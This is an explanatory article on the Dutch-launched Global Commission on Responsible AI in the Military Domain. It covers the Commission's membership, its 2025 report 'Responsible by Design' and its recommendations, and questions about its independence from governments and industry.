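# The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM)

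## What was the Global Commission, and how did it work?

The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM, or the Commission) was an international panel of experts that advised states, armed forces and industry on military uses of AI. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs launched it in February 2023. A Dutch think tank, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), ran its secretariat at the ministry's request. The Commission published one main report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), and then closed in September 2025.

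Armed forces use AI for much more than weapons. The Government of the Netherlands' *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025), a letter to parliament from the foreign and defence ministers, lists three other uses: processing intelligence, supporting military decisions and maintaining equipment. A decision support system analyses data and recommends actions to a commander, such as possible targets. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Formal diplomacy has concentrated on autonomous weapons. Since 2016 a group of government experts has discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The Commission belonged to a separate and broader diplomatic effort, the REAIM summits.

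### The REAIM summits

REAIM stands for "responsible AI in the military domain". The Dutch government held the first summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host, in response to a parliamentary motion of April 2019. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), a letter from ministers four months later, about 2,000 people from more than 100 countries took part, including 80 national delegations. Companies, universities and campaign groups attended alongside the diplomats. Outside organisations ran most of the 45 or more breakout sessions, which covered subjects from drone swarms to AI in nuclear command.

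The summit ended with a Call to Action for states to keep up a dialogue that includes all these groups, support research, train staff, and write national strategies for responsible military AI. By GC REAIM's count, 58 states endorsed it, including the United States and China.

The second summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom joined South Korea as co-hosts, and 96 nations sent government representatives. Its outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, covers human involvement, data management, and principles such as explainability, traceability and reliability. Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024) described the Blueprint's guidelines as more practical than the previous year's, though still not legally binding.

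GC REAIM says 63 states endorsed the Blueprint. The Dutch ministers gave the number as 61 in December 2025. Zena Assaad, one of the Commission's advisers, also gave 61 in an article written a week after the summit, *Global powers are grappling with ‘responsible’ use of military AI*, which survives on johansen.se. Late endorsements might explain the higher figure. Assaad also noted that about 30 countries sent a representative but did not endorse the Blueprint. China was one of them, so the Blueprint had slightly more signatories than the first text but lacked one of the two most important military AI powers.

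In 2023, the Dutch ministers justified starting a new series of meetings, REAIM, by saying that most military AI falls outside governments' existing discussions of autonomous weapons. Data analysis, decision support, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance all bear on who gets attacked, but none of them has to involve a weapon that picks its own targets. If software recommends a building and an officer orders the strike, a rule about autonomous weapons may not apply. The Blueprint, in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), accordingly covers command and control, training, information management and logistics. GC REAIM similarly argued that international initiatives had dealt either with civilian AI or narrowly with autonomous weapons, and had neglected the broader strategic effects. REAIM had no power to make rules, and the ministers said it was no substitute for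 formal negotiation on autonomous weapons, which stayed with the UN expert group.

### Mandate and timeline

On the last day of the Hague summit, the Government of the Netherlands (2023) announced a global commission to raise awareness, clarify how to define AI in the military domain, and determine how to develop, manufacture and deploy it responsibly. The commission would also set out the conditions for effective governance. In their June letter, the ministers said that it would give strategic advice on frameworks and regulation, and that they would decide on its membership and assignment with South Korea.

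The published mission statement was milder and no longer mentioned regulation. The Commission was to promote "mutual awareness and understanding" among the many communities working on the governance of military AI, for an initial period of two years. It still had to deliver a report, and HCSS set out three questions for it: what those communities understand by responsible military AI, what needs attention at each stage of a system's life, and which governance mechanisms could help.

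The Commission first met nearly seventeen months after it was announced. Its chair, Byung-se Yun, writes in the report's foreword that he was asked in early 2024 to lead it. Yun was South Korea's foreign minister from 2013 to 2017 and, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM Chair*, a career diplomat for 37 years.

In September 2024, Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Nehal Bhuta joins the Netherlands’ Global Commission on Responsible AI* (2024) announced that Yun would "co-chair" the Commission, and Yun also used the title of co-chair in an October op-ed, but the final report lists Yun as sole chair. None of these documents names a second co-chair or explains the change, so it is unclear whether anyone else ever held the position.

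The Commission met in person five times:

- **Washington, 8–9 July 2024.** The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, was the partner for this first meeting, which coincided with a NATO summit. HCSS (2024) also describes a symposium on 10 July, organised with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, where Commissioners shared preliminary conclusions with local experts.
- **Seoul, 11 September 2024.** The Commissioners met the day after the REAIM summit and held a symposium on 12 September. HCSS's *Second GC REAIM Meeting Seoul, South Korea* credits the Seoul International Law Academy, which Yun chairs, with supporting both events.
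- **Stellenbosch, South Africa, 12–14 November 2024.** The dates come from HCSS's *GC REAIM Regional Meeting Washington D.C*, which names the Defence Artificial Intelligence Research Unit as partner. An earlier plan had put the meeting in Cape Town.
- **Abu Dhabi, May 2025.** HCSS had scheduled this meeting for 6–8 May with Trends Research & Advisory, a research centre.
- **The Hague, 24–25 June 2025.** The last meeting took place at HCSS's own offices during another NATO summit, with a symposium on 26 June, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM Regional Meeting The Hague, The Netherlands*.

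The report came out in late September 2025. *Responsible by Design* (2025), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), dates it to 24 September. The Dutch ministers give 23 September and add that Prime Minister Dick Schoof presented it to the UN General Assembly.

The Commission's work ended with publication, although it had been set up for "an initial period of two years", which left room for an extension. In January 2025 a commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, suggested that states backing the Blueprint fund a larger mandate so that the Commission could help working groups put it into practice. The Commission closed eight months later. Former members have continued to speak at events, including the third REAIM summit in February 2026.

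### How the Commission produced its report

The chair and 17 Commissioners were responsible for the text. They divided the subject into workstreams, with eight Commissioners serving as facilitators or co-facilitators. A drafting committee of five (Thompson Chengeta, Denise Garcia, Michael Horowitz, Jeroen van den Hoven and Jimena Sofia Viveros Alvarez) did much to shape the structure and content. Four of the five were also facilitators or co-facilitators, so nine of the 17 Commissioners had at least one of these roles.

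An Expert Advisory Group, with 31 members listed in the final report, advised the Commissioners. Its members did not have to endorse the result, and GC REAIM states that the conclusions do not necessarily reflect their views. Three of them, Zena Assaad, Ariel Conn and Jessica Dorsey, reviewed drafts throughout. Outsiders did not always distinguish between advisors and Commissioners. For example, Utrecht University's *Jessica Dorsey appointed as Expert Advisor for GC REAIM* also calls Dorsey a member of the Commission.

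Advisers also wrote policy notes under their own names. HCSS's *GC REAIM Publications* lists nine, on subjects such as the risks of generative AI in weapon systems and the emerging norm of human control. The advisers chose their own topics and did not write on behalf of the Commission as a whole.

The advisers had more direct military experience than the Commissioners. As of December 2024, they included Adam Hepworth, a lieutenant colonel and the Australian Army's technical director for AI, and Roy Lindelauf, a former Apache pilot who led a data science centre at the Dutch defence ministry (HCSS, 2024). Another, Boris Saavedra, was a retired Venezuelan air force general who taught at the US National Defense University. Two more advisers, Giacomo Persi Paoli and Yasmin Afina, worked at the UN's disarmament research institute, and others came from think tanks and law faculties, two of them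 in China.

Three HCSS staff made up the secretariat: Michel Rademaker as its head, Tim Sweijs as scientific advisor, and Sofia Romansky as project coordinator and "penholder", the diplomatic term for the person who keeps the working text. The secretariat was finalising the report when the Commissioners met for the last time in June 2025. The draft went out for comment twice, first in a "red teaming" exercise (an invitation to look for weaknesses) in February and March 2025, then in a "silent procedure" in July and August, a diplomatic practice in which a text stands unless someone objects before the deadline.

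### Who the Commissioners were

The table gives each Commissioner's main affiliation and their region on HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map*. HCSS lists no institution for Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London.

| Commissioner | Affiliation | Region on the map | Role in drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patricia Adusei-Poku | Ghana Data Protection Commission | Africa | |
| Saeed Aldhaheri | University of Dubai | Middle East and North Africa | |
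| Nehal Bhuta | University of Edinburgh | Europe | Facilitator |
| Thompson Chengeta | Liverpool John Moores University | Africa | Facilitator, drafter |
| Missy Cummings | George Mason University | North America | |
| Denise Garcia | Northeastern University | Latin America | Facilitator, drafter |
| Michael Horowitz | University of Pennsylvania | North America | Drafter |
| Pak Shun Ng | Singapore Ministry of Defence | Asia | |
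| Mary Ellen O'Connell | University of Notre Dame | North America | Facilitator |
| Kenneth Payne | King's College London | Europe | |
| Balaraman Ravindran | Indian Institute of Technology Madras | Asia | |
| Stuart Russell | University of California | North America | Facilitator |
| Jeroen van den Hoven | Delft University of Technology | Europe | Facilitator, drafter |
| Jimena Sofia Viveros Alvarez | IQuilibriumAI | Central America | Facilitator, drafter |
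| Toby Walsh | University of New South Wales | Oceania | |
| Bruce Watson | National Security Centre of Excellence Canada; African Cybersecurity Centre of Excellence | Africa | Facilitator |
| Yi Zeng | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Asia | |

In June 2023 the Dutch ministers had promised people from politics, policy, academia, business and civil society, but most of the 17 Commissioners were academics. Twelve worked at universities and Zeng worked at a state research academy. Two held government or military posts (Adusei-Poku and Ng) and one ran a company (Viveros). Watson's two centres are hard to assign to any sector, and unless one of them counts as civil society, no Commissioner worked in that sector. None worked for a campaign group, a humanitarian organisation, a major AI developer or an arms manufacturer. In 2024 Edinburgh Law School described the members as leading figures from government,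 academia and civil society, without mentioning industry. Some had wider experience than their current jobs suggest. Adusei-Poku, for example, had been global director for data protection at the charity World Vision International, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM Commissioner*.

HCSS's map places seven Commissioners in North America and Europe and ten elsewhere. It lists Garcia under Latin America and Chengeta and Watson under Africa, but Garcia works in Boston, Chengeta in Liverpool and Watson at least partly in Canada. If Commissioners are counted by where they work, with Watson counted under Canada, ten are in North America and Europe and seven are elsewhere. The drafting roles were more regionally concentrated than the membership, and none of the five Commissioners from Asia, the Middle East and Oceania was a facilitator or drafter.

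The map also includes Marietje Schaake, a Stanford policy fellow and former member of the European Parliament, who does not appear in the final report. In the video commentary *AI and war*, she had urged governments to extend their AI safety talks to military use. Without her, the listed Commissioners included no former legislator, and Yun was the only senior political figure among them.

The academics, who made up the majority, varied in their views and careers. Russell co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI and has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons. Horowitz is a political scientist who had worked on emerging technology at the US Department of Defense. O'Connell is an international lawyer known for arguing that many American drone strikes were illegal. Zeng studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics, and kept a Chinese voice in the Commission after Beijing declined to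 endorse the Blueprint.

### A "non-state" body

The Commission was non-state in the limited sense that its members did not sit as national delegates. A foreign ministry created it, planned to agree its membership with another government, and invited at least some members itself, including Bhuta, according to Edinburgh Law School. But the ministers called the members independent, and the report presents its conclusions as the judgement of the chair and Commissioners alone. Those conclusions did not need any government's approval and were not binding on any government.

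Two Commissioners fit this description less well. Adusei-Poku headed a state regulator for at least part of the Commission's existence, but had left that post by November 2025, when GhanaWeb published *Patricia Adusei-Poku urges stronger commitment to data governance implementation* (2025). Ng was a serving brigadier general. HCSS's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2025), the programme for a June 2025 panel, lists Ng as both a Commissioner and the Singapore defence ministry's group chief for policy and strategy.

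## What does "Responsible by Design" say and recommend?

Responsibility by design, the report's central idea, means dealing with legal and ethical problems while people are planning and building a military AI system, instead of leaving them to its users. GC REAIM applies the idea to institutions as well as software. For example, an army that buys a well-tested targeting tool also needs to train its officers to question the results.

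The argument for starting early is practical. Machine learning systems, which find patterns in data instead of following rules that programmers write, often perform badly when conditions differ from their training data. An officer using a system trained to recognise tanks in desert photographs might get wrong answers in a snowy forest without knowing why, and could hardly retrain it during a battle. The Commissioners credit this point to a 2024 white paper from the IEEE Standards Association, which writes technical standards for engineers. Because end users may have little capacity to fix a system's underlying flaws, other people have to find them sooner.

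### Who can act, and when

The Commission also took its nine-stage lifecycle from the white paper. It describes each group's job separately from the stages, so the last column matches groups to stages only approximately.

| Stage | Main work | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Define the system's purpose and limits; weigh political, legal and ethical trade-offs | Policymakers, senior commanders |
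| Research and development | Collect and check data; build the system; begin tests and legal reviews | Scientists, developers |
| Procurement | Check that the system meets military needs | Acquisition officials, budget managers |
| Testing and evaluation | Verify that it does what its designers intended | Developers, acquisition officials |
| Education and training | Prepare political leaders, commanders and users | Commanders, developers, operators |
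| Political and strategic considerations | Make sure that leaders understand how the system could fail | Political leaders, top commanders |
| Operational command | Decide when to use the system; maintain and update it | Operational commanders, developers |
| Tactical use | Monitor the system in the field | Tactical commanders, operators |
| Review, reuse or retirement | Decide whether to keep, change or dispose of it | Commanders, operators, developers |

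Legal advisers have a role at every stage. The stages can overlap or come in a different order, and five activities continue through all of them: legal and ethical evaluation, testing and maintenance, training, risk assessment, and keeping track of who is responsible for what.

The lifecycle assigns tasks better than it assigns authority. The Commission calls for "termination obligations", which it explains elsewhere as a duty to shut down a system that people can no longer control. It does not say who could order a shutdown, or who could cancel a project earlier if the lawyers objected.

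### How the Commission chose its priorities

GC REAIM did not think that every military use of AI needed the same attention. It sorted military activities into twelve kinds and rated each one low, moderate or high on four criteria:

- how far the use differs from civilian uses of AI
- how much it involves safety-critical systems, whose failure could kill people or cause other serious damage
- how heavily it depends on machine learning
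- how easily a failure could spread to other systems and activities

Command, control and communications, the systems through which commanders direct their forces, rates high on all four criteria. These systems are specific to the military, mistakes in them can have grave consequences, their AI tools rely heavily on machine learning, and a failure could affect every other kind of operation. Health and medicine rates high only on safety. Military doctors use AI much as civilian doctors do, dependence on machine learning is moderate, and the risk of cascading failure is low. The Commission therefore gives medicine a lower priority, even though errors can kill patients. The method identifies where military AI needs its own governance rather than where AI could do the most harm.

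Four areas ranked highest: command, control and communications; intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; platforms and weapons systems; and cyber and information operations. The Commission added that research and testing, procurement, and training also need attention, because mistakes there affect everything that follows.

The ratings rest on the members' collective judgement, gathered at meetings and during drafting. There are no published scores from individual members and no rule for combining the four ratings into one priority, which makes some results hard to explain. For example, the Commission calls human augmentation, such as brain-computer interfaces for soldiers, "a high priority" in its table but leaves it out of the top four, partly because other categories cover the same issues. The ratings are a reasonable expert opinion about where to start, but another group using the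 same criteria could get a different list.

### Decision support systems as a test case

The Commission made decision support systems its main case study, although they have no separate row in the ratings because they serve several kinds of activity. These systems can describe a situation, predict what might happen or recommend what to do. Singapore's armed forces, for example, have been testing and gradually deploying a command system that matches weapons to targets and proposes strike options.

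AI decision support systems can seem safer than autonomous weapons because a person makes the final decision. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note for the Commission, argues that this assumption has led people to underestimate the systems' effects. Software errors seem less important if everyone expects a human to catch them. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by the US think tank IAPS, says that the same assumption has limited scrutiny by policymakers, and that the main US policy on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that recommends targets.

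Suppose that a system recommends striking a building and estimates that three civilians will die. International humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought and protects civilians and captured or wounded fighters, prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. This is the rule of proportionality. It contains no formula, so the commander has to make a judgement, and GC REAIM describes several ways in which software could distort it:

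- **Automation bias.** The commander accepts the recommendation despite contrary evidence, such as a report that families are sheltering in the building.
- **Anchoring.** The first estimate of three deaths keeps influencing the commander after new information suggests a much higher number.
- **Loss of skill.** After years of relying on the software, the commander can no longer assess proportionality without it.

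Dorsey sees these problems as part of a longer trend towards relying on numbers in targeting. Before AI, militaries were already using casualty models and a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a threshold for expected civilian deaths. Dorsey argues that AI's speed and scale could make this trend worse.

The Commission's evidence for these biases comes largely from psychology, legal analysis and research on automation in other settings, including aircraft cockpits. It gives no figures for how often commanders make such errors with military AI. ANU (2025), reporting on an academic project about decisions to go to war, also warned that automation bias could make leaders less likely to use and maintain their own expertise, but it presented this as a potential complication, not a measured effect. The Commission also acknowledges little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces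 civilian harm.

Under the lifecycle guidance, work on the imagined targeting system would begin long before the strike. Lawyers and other experts would identify the applicable rules and plan how to meet them. Developers would consult the intended users and check the data for bias and enemy manipulation. They could also build in "defeaters", signals that give an operator reason to question or override a recommendation, such as a warning that a photograph is out of date. Testers would hold the system to the same standard as other safety-critical equipment and retest it after significant updates. Commanders would train to recognise bias and keep up their own skills.

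Once the system was in use, logs would record its settings, its outputs and the points where people intervened. If it produced something unexpected, the military would investigate whether staff had followed procedure and reconsider whether to keep using it.

Much of this would help with automation bias and loss of skill. The Commission pays less attention to anchoring. For example, it does not propose that commanders make their own estimate before they see the computer's. It worries that humans will become "rubber stampers", but it sets no minimum time for checking a recommendation and no maximum error rate, so two armies with very different practices could both say they had followed its advice.

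### Who answers for a mistake

The Commission treats responsibility as shared by many people across a system's lifecycle, but legal responsibility differs greatly among states, soldiers, commanders and companies. A state is responsible for unlawful acts by its forces even if an autonomous system influenced the decision. Individual soldiers can face criminal charges, but prosecutors must prove their state of mind, which could be difficult if an officer honestly relied on a bad recommendation. Commanders can be held responsible for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. GC REAIM warns against applying this doctrine to machines as if they were subordinates. International law imposes no direct liability on companies, so the Commission can only urge developers to behave responsibly.

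This makes detailed records important, since investigators cannot assign shared responsibility without knowing who decided what. It is also in tension with the Commission's second guiding principle, that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". The argument for responsibility by design was that operators often cannot fix problems that others built into the system.

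### Principles and recommendations

"Responsible by Design" sets out three guiding principles. The first is that military AI must comply with international law and be guided by widely shared ethical principles, to help preserve life and peace. The second requires structured design, development and testing that protect human agency and responsibility. The third requires institutions to give people the training and tools to make informed decisions.

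The five core recommendations are more specific:

1. Base the development and use of military AI on international law and relevant ethical principles, including by spelling out which uses are unlawful.
2. Agree, "at a legally binding level", that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility across the lifecycle, with rigorous training and testing.
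4. Establish a permanent international dialogue that includes states, industry and civil society. A yearly REAIM meeting could be the starting point.
5. Create a central network of experts to share knowledge and help states build their capacity.

The Commission then gives guidance for particular groups. It asks **militaries** to record what commanders intend a system to do and to update their rules of engagement, which tell forces when and how they may use force. Systems should alert an operator when an unexpected situation threatens the lives of protected people, such as civilians. Operators should have secure channels for reporting misuse or malfunctions. As the Commission often points out, much of this extends existing military practice to AI. That should make the guidance easier to adopt, but it also means the guidance changes less.

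For **states**, the most ambitious proposal is a legally binding agreement on preventing AI incidents, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. The Commission credits that agreement with greatly reducing the risk of accidental clashes. However, naval officers could see the ship they were trying to avoid, while an AI incident might begin with a software error that the other side cannot observe. The Commission leaves it to future institutions to define the categories of incident. It also suggests that states publish national strategies and testing standards, and possibly negotiate a framework convention, a treaty that sets general commitments for later agreements to fill in.

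The guidance for **industry** recommends that companies measure error rates across protected groups, give staff clear ways to raise ethical concerns, and find a way to track whether militaries repurpose their products. Tracking would be hard for companies that release their models openly, because they have little control over a model once anyone can download it. One of the Commission's examples is ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool that Chinese army researchers built on Meta's Llama model.

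### What the advisers contributed

Some of the more detailed ideas draw on the advisers' policy notes. HCSS's *GC REAIM Expert Policy Note Series* gives the total as 19 and summarises six, while its publications page lists nine. In one note, Edson Prestes and two colleagues argue that militaries need precise shared definitions of what AI can and cannot do. The Commission accordingly proposes an international repository of AI concepts.

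*The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2025) calls for caution about putting AI that generates text, images or other content into weapons, because doing so could lead to accidents, misuse and weaker human control. The Commission cites this note in its advice on incident reporting and repeated testing. *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (Yang, 2025) argues for assessing the law in context, with separate attention to autonomous weapons and cyber operations. Herwin Meerveld and Roy Lindelauf break context down further, with a framework that distinguishes 75 situations in which militaries might use AI.

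The report proposes a database of military AI capabilities, based on work by Ariel Conn, Zena Assaad and Catherine Tessier. Entries would cover a tool's intended uses, known risks and testing. Entries for weapons could also describe the code and algorithms. This information would help in assessing risk, but states keep much of it secret, and the Commission does not explain why they would share it with rivals.

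### A binding nuclear agreement, or a declaration

In the heading of its nuclear recommendation, "Responsible by Design" calls for a legally binding agreement, but the explanation below it says that states should pursue their commitments "through either national policy declarations or an international agreement". A government can usually change a policy declaration by itself, while a treaty creates legal obligations to other states.

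The weaker version would add little for some nuclear powers. GC REAIM says that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have already committed to human control in some form. It cites a 2022 working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, and a 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese presidents, which support the claim for every state except Russia. The Commission mentions no commitments by the other nuclear-armed states, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, for which even a declaration could be a real step.

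Both versions cover only the decision to authorise a nuclear attack. The Commission discusses wider dangers, including enemy interference with AI in nuclear command systems and fear of a rapid AI-enabled first strike. An AI early-warning system could also give false information to a president who kept full formal control. In the foreword, Yun promises "redlines on AI involvement in nuclear decision-making", which sounds broader than the recommendation.

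### Autonomous weapons

The Commission does not recommend a new ban on autonomous weapons. It says that existing law already prohibits any weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, causes unnecessary suffering, or does widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. It also reports growing international support for prohibiting some systems and regulating others. It quotes a UN advisory body that wanted a red line against AI selecting and engaging targets autonomously, but does not adopt that red line. In its conclusion, the Commission proposes only to continue working on the issue, including with the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

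Several Commissioners had taken a much firmer position. In 2023 Stuart Russell argued in the title of a *Nature* article that the war in Ukraine "shows why the world must enact a ban". The same year, Mary Ellen O'Connell called a ban "a legal and ethical mandate" in the title of a journal article. Toby Walsh has also campaigned for one. The work by Michael Horowitz that the Commission cites focuses more on confidence-building measures, such as the rules for ships and aircraft in the 1972 agreement. Someone could support both, but confidence-building measures reduce the risks of weapons that states keep, while a ban would remove the weapons.

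The Commission accommodated these views in its footnotes. It cites Russell's call for a ban, alongside an article by Horowitz, as evidence that armed groups and states are already using AI to make cheap attack drones. It cites O'Connell's article for the view that what matters is whether the user can comply with the law. Readers would not learn from the main text that Russell or O'Connell wanted a ban. Horowitz was on the drafting committee and the three supporters of a ban were not, but the Commission published no dissents, so it is unclear who argued for what. In an earlier submission to the UN, GC REAIM made no concrete proposals because its members and advisers were still deliberating.

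Some of the text sounds closer to the campaigners. The Commission writes that "it has been established" that autonomous weapons have a "war bias" unless they have strong oversight and transparent design. For the bias, it cites a 2024 paper on language models in military and diplomatic decision-making. The Commission's claim is much too strong, because evidence that a language model recommends escalation does not show how a drone or missile-defence system behaves.

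The Commission had options between a complete ban and no new rules. *Restrictions on AI Weapons in Specific Situations* (Park, 2025), a note by one of the Commission's advisers, considers when humanitarian law could restrict autonomous weapons, and stresses human control before, during and after an attack. The ICRC (2026) proposes a more detailed plan, a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The treaty would limit the targets, area and duration of operation of other autonomous weapons, and allow militaries to use them only where no civilians were present. None of the Commission's five core recommendations is this specific. A state could plausibly follow all five and still deploy a weapon that finds and kills enemy soldiers without further human action, as long as its lawyers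 found the weapon compatible with existing law.

The Commission left open which autonomous weapons, if any, states should newly prohibit, which allowed Russell, O'Connell, Walsh and a former Pentagon official to all sign the text. Governments that oppose a ban can use its advice on testing and training without changing their position. The broader scope also covers decision support systems. The drawback is that states got no answer on new prohibitions from a panel that included several of the best-known participants in the debate over autonomous weapons.

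## How independent was the Commission of governments and industry?

No government had to approve the Commission's conclusions, and there is no public evidence that any government dictated them. But the Dutch foreign ministry initiated the Commission and gave it its assignment, and ten ministries from six countries commented on its drafts. Its visible ties to companies were much weaker. Independence here could refer to who chose the members, who paid, who could change the text, or who had a stake in the advice.

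### Who chose the members

The Dutch foreign ministry probably had the most influence over membership. It planned to choose the members jointly with South Korea, and it invited at least one, Bhuta, itself. Yun does not say who asked him to become chair. Neither the ministry nor HCSS seems to have published selection criteria, a list of candidates, or a record of which government proposed whom, so it is unclear why so few members came from business or civil society. Companies may have declined invitations or never received any.

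The Commission included three supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons. One of them, O'Connell, was also a critic of drone strikes by the United States, an ally of both organising governments. A ministry that wanted a compliant panel would probably have chosen other people.

The ministry had more control over the Commission's question than over its answers. Asking how to use military AI responsibly presupposes that armed forces will use it.

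### Who paid

The Commission's budget is not public. GC REAIM acknowledges eight organisations that supported its activities or took part in them, including Brookings, Britain's foreign ministry and HCSS itself, but does not separate money from other help, such as venues or staff time. Yun also thanks the Dutch and South Korean governments for "unwavering support" without saying what they gave.

The clearest information is about the advisers' policy notes, a series that Britain's foreign ministry funded. HCSS says the authors were free to choose their topics. That is a useful protection, but it does not show whether British officials saw the notes before publication.

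HCSS's own accounts help only a little, because they group its clients in broad income brackets. According to HCSS's *Finance transparency*, the think tank is funded by contract research and grants, and also develops its own initiatives. *Client Overview 2022* (2023), which covers the year before the Commission's launch, lists the Dutch foreign and defence ministries in the highest bracket, above €500,000 each. Both were still there in *Client Overview 2023* (2023). So the foreign ministry gave the secretariat to an organisation that already depended on it for a good deal of income.

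HCSS's *Client Overview 2025* (2025) puts the same two ministries between €500,000 and €2 million. If the foreign ministry paid for the Commission through HCSS, that year's share was therefore at most €2 million, and it could have been far less, because the brackets cover everything HCSS did for a client. Other 2025 clients included:

- the US Department of Defense (€100,000 to €500,000)
- the Korea Foundation, a South Korean public diplomacy agency (€50,000 to €100,000)
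- Microsoft (€50,000 to €100,000)
- Britain's foreign ministry (€10,000 to €50,000)

HCSS's revised list, *Client Overview 2025* (2026), keeps the two Dutch ministries, the US Department of Defense, the Korea Foundation and Microsoft in the same brackets. None of the lists links payments to projects, so it is unclear whether the British figure includes payment for the policy notes.

HCSS began publishing these lists after a dispute over its independence. In May 2023, three months after the Commission's launch, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant published an article about the think tank. HCSS (2023) replied that the article contained several untruths, that more than 95% of its research became public, and that its publications always named the client. It also promised to publish a list of its clients every year. The reply mentions HCSS's media commentary on energy and the war in Ukraine, but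 not the Commission.

HCSS allows itself to withhold some clients' names for reasons of national security or company confidentiality, but it says it always discloses the funding sources of its published research. The Commission's report falls somewhat short of that standard, because it identifies which ministry started the project but not who paid for what.

### Who could change the text

GC REAIM describes the text as the "independent judgement" of the chair and Commissioners. However, HCSS staff held the pen, and outsiders commented in two rounds. GC REAIM thanks the commenters in a single list, without showing who took part in which round:

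| Type | Commenters |
|---|---|
| Governments | Kenya (defence ministry); Netherlands, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom (foreign and defence ministries); Singapore (defence ministry) |
| International and humanitarian bodies | One person from the International Committee of the Red Cross; one from the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in defence and security start-ups |
| Research and advocacy | Five people from the Center for AI and Digital Policy; Netta Goussac of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) |
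| No affiliation given | Rosanna Fanni; Heidy Khlaaf |

Five of the six governments that officially commented on a draft had already hosted or co-hosted a REAIM summit, and the sixth, Spain, would soon do so. Neither the United States nor China was among the six. The official comments therefore came from the governments most committed to the REAIM process, though others may have received a draft and not replied.

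The Commissioners met twice more after the first round of comments, the red teaming exercise of February and March 2025, which gave them time to argue about them in person.

The silent procedure of July and August came after the last meeting. When governments use this procedure among themselves, any one of them can usually block the text by objecting in time. The rules of GC REAIM's procedure are not public. If the ministries could block the text, they had something close to a veto, but if they could only comment, the Commissioners were free to ignore the comments. GC REAIM says the ministries submitted comments, which suggests the weaker role, and perhaps only the Commissioners' silence counted as consent.

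Asking ministries for comments was sensible, because defence officials know how armies buy and use software, and the Commission wanted them to follow its advice. But nobody outside the process can see what the comments changed.

It is unclear why the nuclear recommendation has a binding heading but a softer explanation. Britain was the only nuclear-armed state among the commenters, and a British official might have asked for the softer wording. But the Commissioners might equally have disagreed among themselves, or the editors might have missed the inconsistency. It is also unclear how the compromise on autonomous weapons came about. Comparing the comments from each round with the drafts from before and after it would probably settle both questions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, publishes its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors'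 replies, so it is possible to release such material even when governments are involved.

### Who had a stake in the advice

The Dutch and South Korean governments had started REAIM together and had an interest in its future. The Commission's proposal for a permanent dialogue based on a yearly REAIM meeting may well be good advice, but it also favours the sponsors' own project. A panel without ties to REAIM might have considered alternatives more carefully.

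The Dutch foreign and defence ministers, David van Weel and Ruben Brekelmans, wrote a foreword to the report. They call the report "an important milestone" and hope that it "sparks action", but they do not promise that the Netherlands will carry out any of its recommendations.

Singapore's defence ministry had an official, Pak Shun Ng, on the Commission and also commented on the draft. The report uses the Singapore Armed Forces' new command system as an example. The ministry's involvement gave the Commission practical knowledge that a purely academic panel would have lacked, but it also meant that the ministry helped write and review guidance on a kind of system it has itself.

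HCSS had a commercial stake. Its six managers own all of its shares, and two of them held Commission roles: Michel Rademaker headed the secretariat and Tim Sweijs was scientific advisor. HCSS says that it is not beholden to any external corporate or national interests and that independent auditors check its ethical standards. Still, its owners benefit from good relations with the Dutch ministries. HCSS's *Annual report turbulent 2025 with Tim Sweijs* lists the Commission's report among the think tank's own studies that attracted attention that year, which makes it harder to distinguish the panel from its secretariat.

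Less is known about the Commissioners' personal interests. The report lists their names without declaring payments, consultancies or shareholdings.

### Were companies too absent or too close?

No Commissioner worked for a major AI developer or an arms manufacturer, and no such company appears among the acknowledged commenters. The closest link was to the NATO Innovation Fund, which is an investor. HCSS had technology companies as clients, including the chipmaker NXP in 2023 and Microsoft in 2025, but no public evidence links their money to the Commission. Based on this evidence, the Commission is more likely to have heard too little from industry than too much.

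That could have made its advice less practical. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, list choices by suppliers that affect whether an army can use a system lawfully. Suppliers influence the confidence level the software must reach before it classifies something as a target, how much it does on its own, what data it is trained on, and whether the tests resemble real operations. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, notes that companies make such choices long before anyone uses the system.

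A supplier's engineers could have told the Commission how to measure error rates or track repurposed products when the customer keeps its operational data secret, or why this could not be done.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that AI experts from diverse fields must be directly involved in regulating AI-powered weapons. The Commission did fairly well by that standard because its members included Russell, Walsh and other AI researchers. But a computer science professor may not know how a company tests a classified product or what its contracts allow.

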